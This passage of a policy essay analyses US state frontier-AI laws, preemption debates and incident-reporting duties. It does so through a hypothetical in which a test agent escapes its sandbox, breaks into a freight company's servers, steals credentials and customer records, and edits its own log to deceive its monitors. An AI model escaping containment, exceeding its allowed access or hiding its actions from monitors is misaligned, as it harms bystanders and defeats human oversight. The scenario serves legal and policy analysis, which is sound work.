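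As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November, one of the bill's two sponsors proposed letting stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear, so for now developers have to plan for current state laws.

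### One escape under all these laws

Suppose a Californian developer with $20 billion in revenue tests an unreleased agent in March 2027. The model took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the team has switched off its refusals. On the third day, the agent escapes its sandbox and enters the servers of a freight company in New York. It copies passwords and customer records, edits its own log to hide its route, and causes $3 million of damage, but nobody is hurt.

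Before the test, the developer should have published its framework under SB 53 and filed its statement in Illinois if it develops or operates models there. If the developer promised a sandbox check in its framework and skipped it, California could seek a penalty. If the framework didn't mention sandboxes, the developer may not have broken any rule by starting the test. None of the state laws requires an official or an outside evaluator to approve the test. In Europe, the developer might have had to notify the Commission about the model's size, but the exclusion for testing would probably cover the test itself.

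During the test, the duties depend even more on the developer's own promises. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but sets no time limit for stopping a run. The 24-hour rule would apply if the agent had entered a hospital's systems and put patients at imminent risk, and the event met the definition of a critical safety incident.

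After the test, the developer would have to decide whether the incident was reportable. No one was killed or injured, and the $3 million in damage is far below the $1 billion threshold. The incident could still be reportable because the agent edited a log and so deceived the developer's monitors. The exemption for evaluations would not apply, since a hacking test is not designed to bring out deception. The developer could still argue that one edited log did not demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. If it accepted that the incident qualified, it would have 15 days to report to California and 72 hours to report to New York. If the agent had done the same damage without hiding anything, California would probably not require a report.

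The California and Illinois laws also do not require the developer to tell the freight company. The federal practices recommend doing so, but they are voluntary. State data breach laws generally require the organisation that holds customers' data, in this case the freight company, to notify those customers. The freight company could therefore have a clearer legal duty than the developer, but might not know about the breach until the developer chose to tell it.

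Ordinary computer-crime law is poorly suited to cases where an agent being tested breaks into a real company's network. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors would have to prove that a person had this intent, but the developer's staff could truthfully say that they had told the agent to attack only the test network. The case would be stronger if the staff knew the agent was inside a real company and let it continue.

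The freight company could sue for negligence instead. It would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, tested the agent carelessly and caused the damage. A court might be reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between companies that have no contract. Still, earlier incidents would make it hard for the developer to argue that an escape was unforeseeable, and SB 53 preserves existing remedies. In the version of the RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate, legislators wrote that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but victims cannot sue for violations of the state's law.

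The company might also argue that high-capacity testing is an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, for which a defendant can be liable even if it was careful. This argument would fit Mogull's comparison with chemical plants, but a court would have to extend an old doctrine to software. Under SB 813, an audit against one of the state's standards would be relevant evidence in such a case but would not settle it. All of these claims come after the damage is done, and a small firm may not be able to afford them.

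### Binding rules or voluntary ones

California's legislators justified SB 53 partly by finding that major developers already published safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The summer's incidents support that finding, because several came to light only after one company's disclosure prompted another to search its records. McNerney argues that California had to act because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to. A supporter of the Illinois law, quoted by the Daily Herald, warns that without it a few companies could "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people".

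That last argument is the strongest for rules that apply before release, because bystanders such as the freight company have no say in the test. A voluntary rule protects them only if the developer gives their losses as much weight as its own.

Opponents make several arguments, some of which are about who should regulate. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) argues that large companies can afford lawyers to deal with many state laws while start-ups cannot. This objection has some force against AI regulation generally, but less here, because the heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate covers far more than laws on frontier models, and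 most of it is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the group assumes would follow.

The group's chief executive, Matt Schruers, described his aim as "a harmonized national approach" in a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). A single national law could be binding and strict, so his argument does not in itself favour voluntary rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states can experiment while Congress hesitates. He accepted a federal role in addressing catastrophic risks but opposed a three-year freeze on state laws, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

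The better argument for voluntary rules is that nobody yet knows how to measure some of what auditors would need to check. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because auditors lack objective standards, and warned that a registry could make weak audits look official. This is a serious worry because developers' frameworks contain few pass marks. A supporter of the bill replied that businesses depend on audited accounts, but financial auditors can check those accounts against detailed accounting rules, while AI auditors mostly have to rely on standards the developer wrote.

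In its slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum warns against incident-reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis and against reporting duties that companies trigger by accident when they share information. A developer that fears triggering a 72-hour deadline might well tell its competitors less about a near-miss. But the deadlines themselves look manageable, because Illinois initially requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description, and the developer can amend its report later.

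These objections are much weaker against a duty to notify the owner of any system that a developer's agent enters without permission. This would not require an agreed measure of capability or a new profession of auditors, and it would cost developers little if their agents stayed within the systems they were allowed to use. OpenAI and Anthropic both contacted victims within days of learning what had happened, so the deadline could be short. The law would also have to require developers to monitor tests and keep the logs, because otherwise those that monitored less would find fewer intrusions to report.
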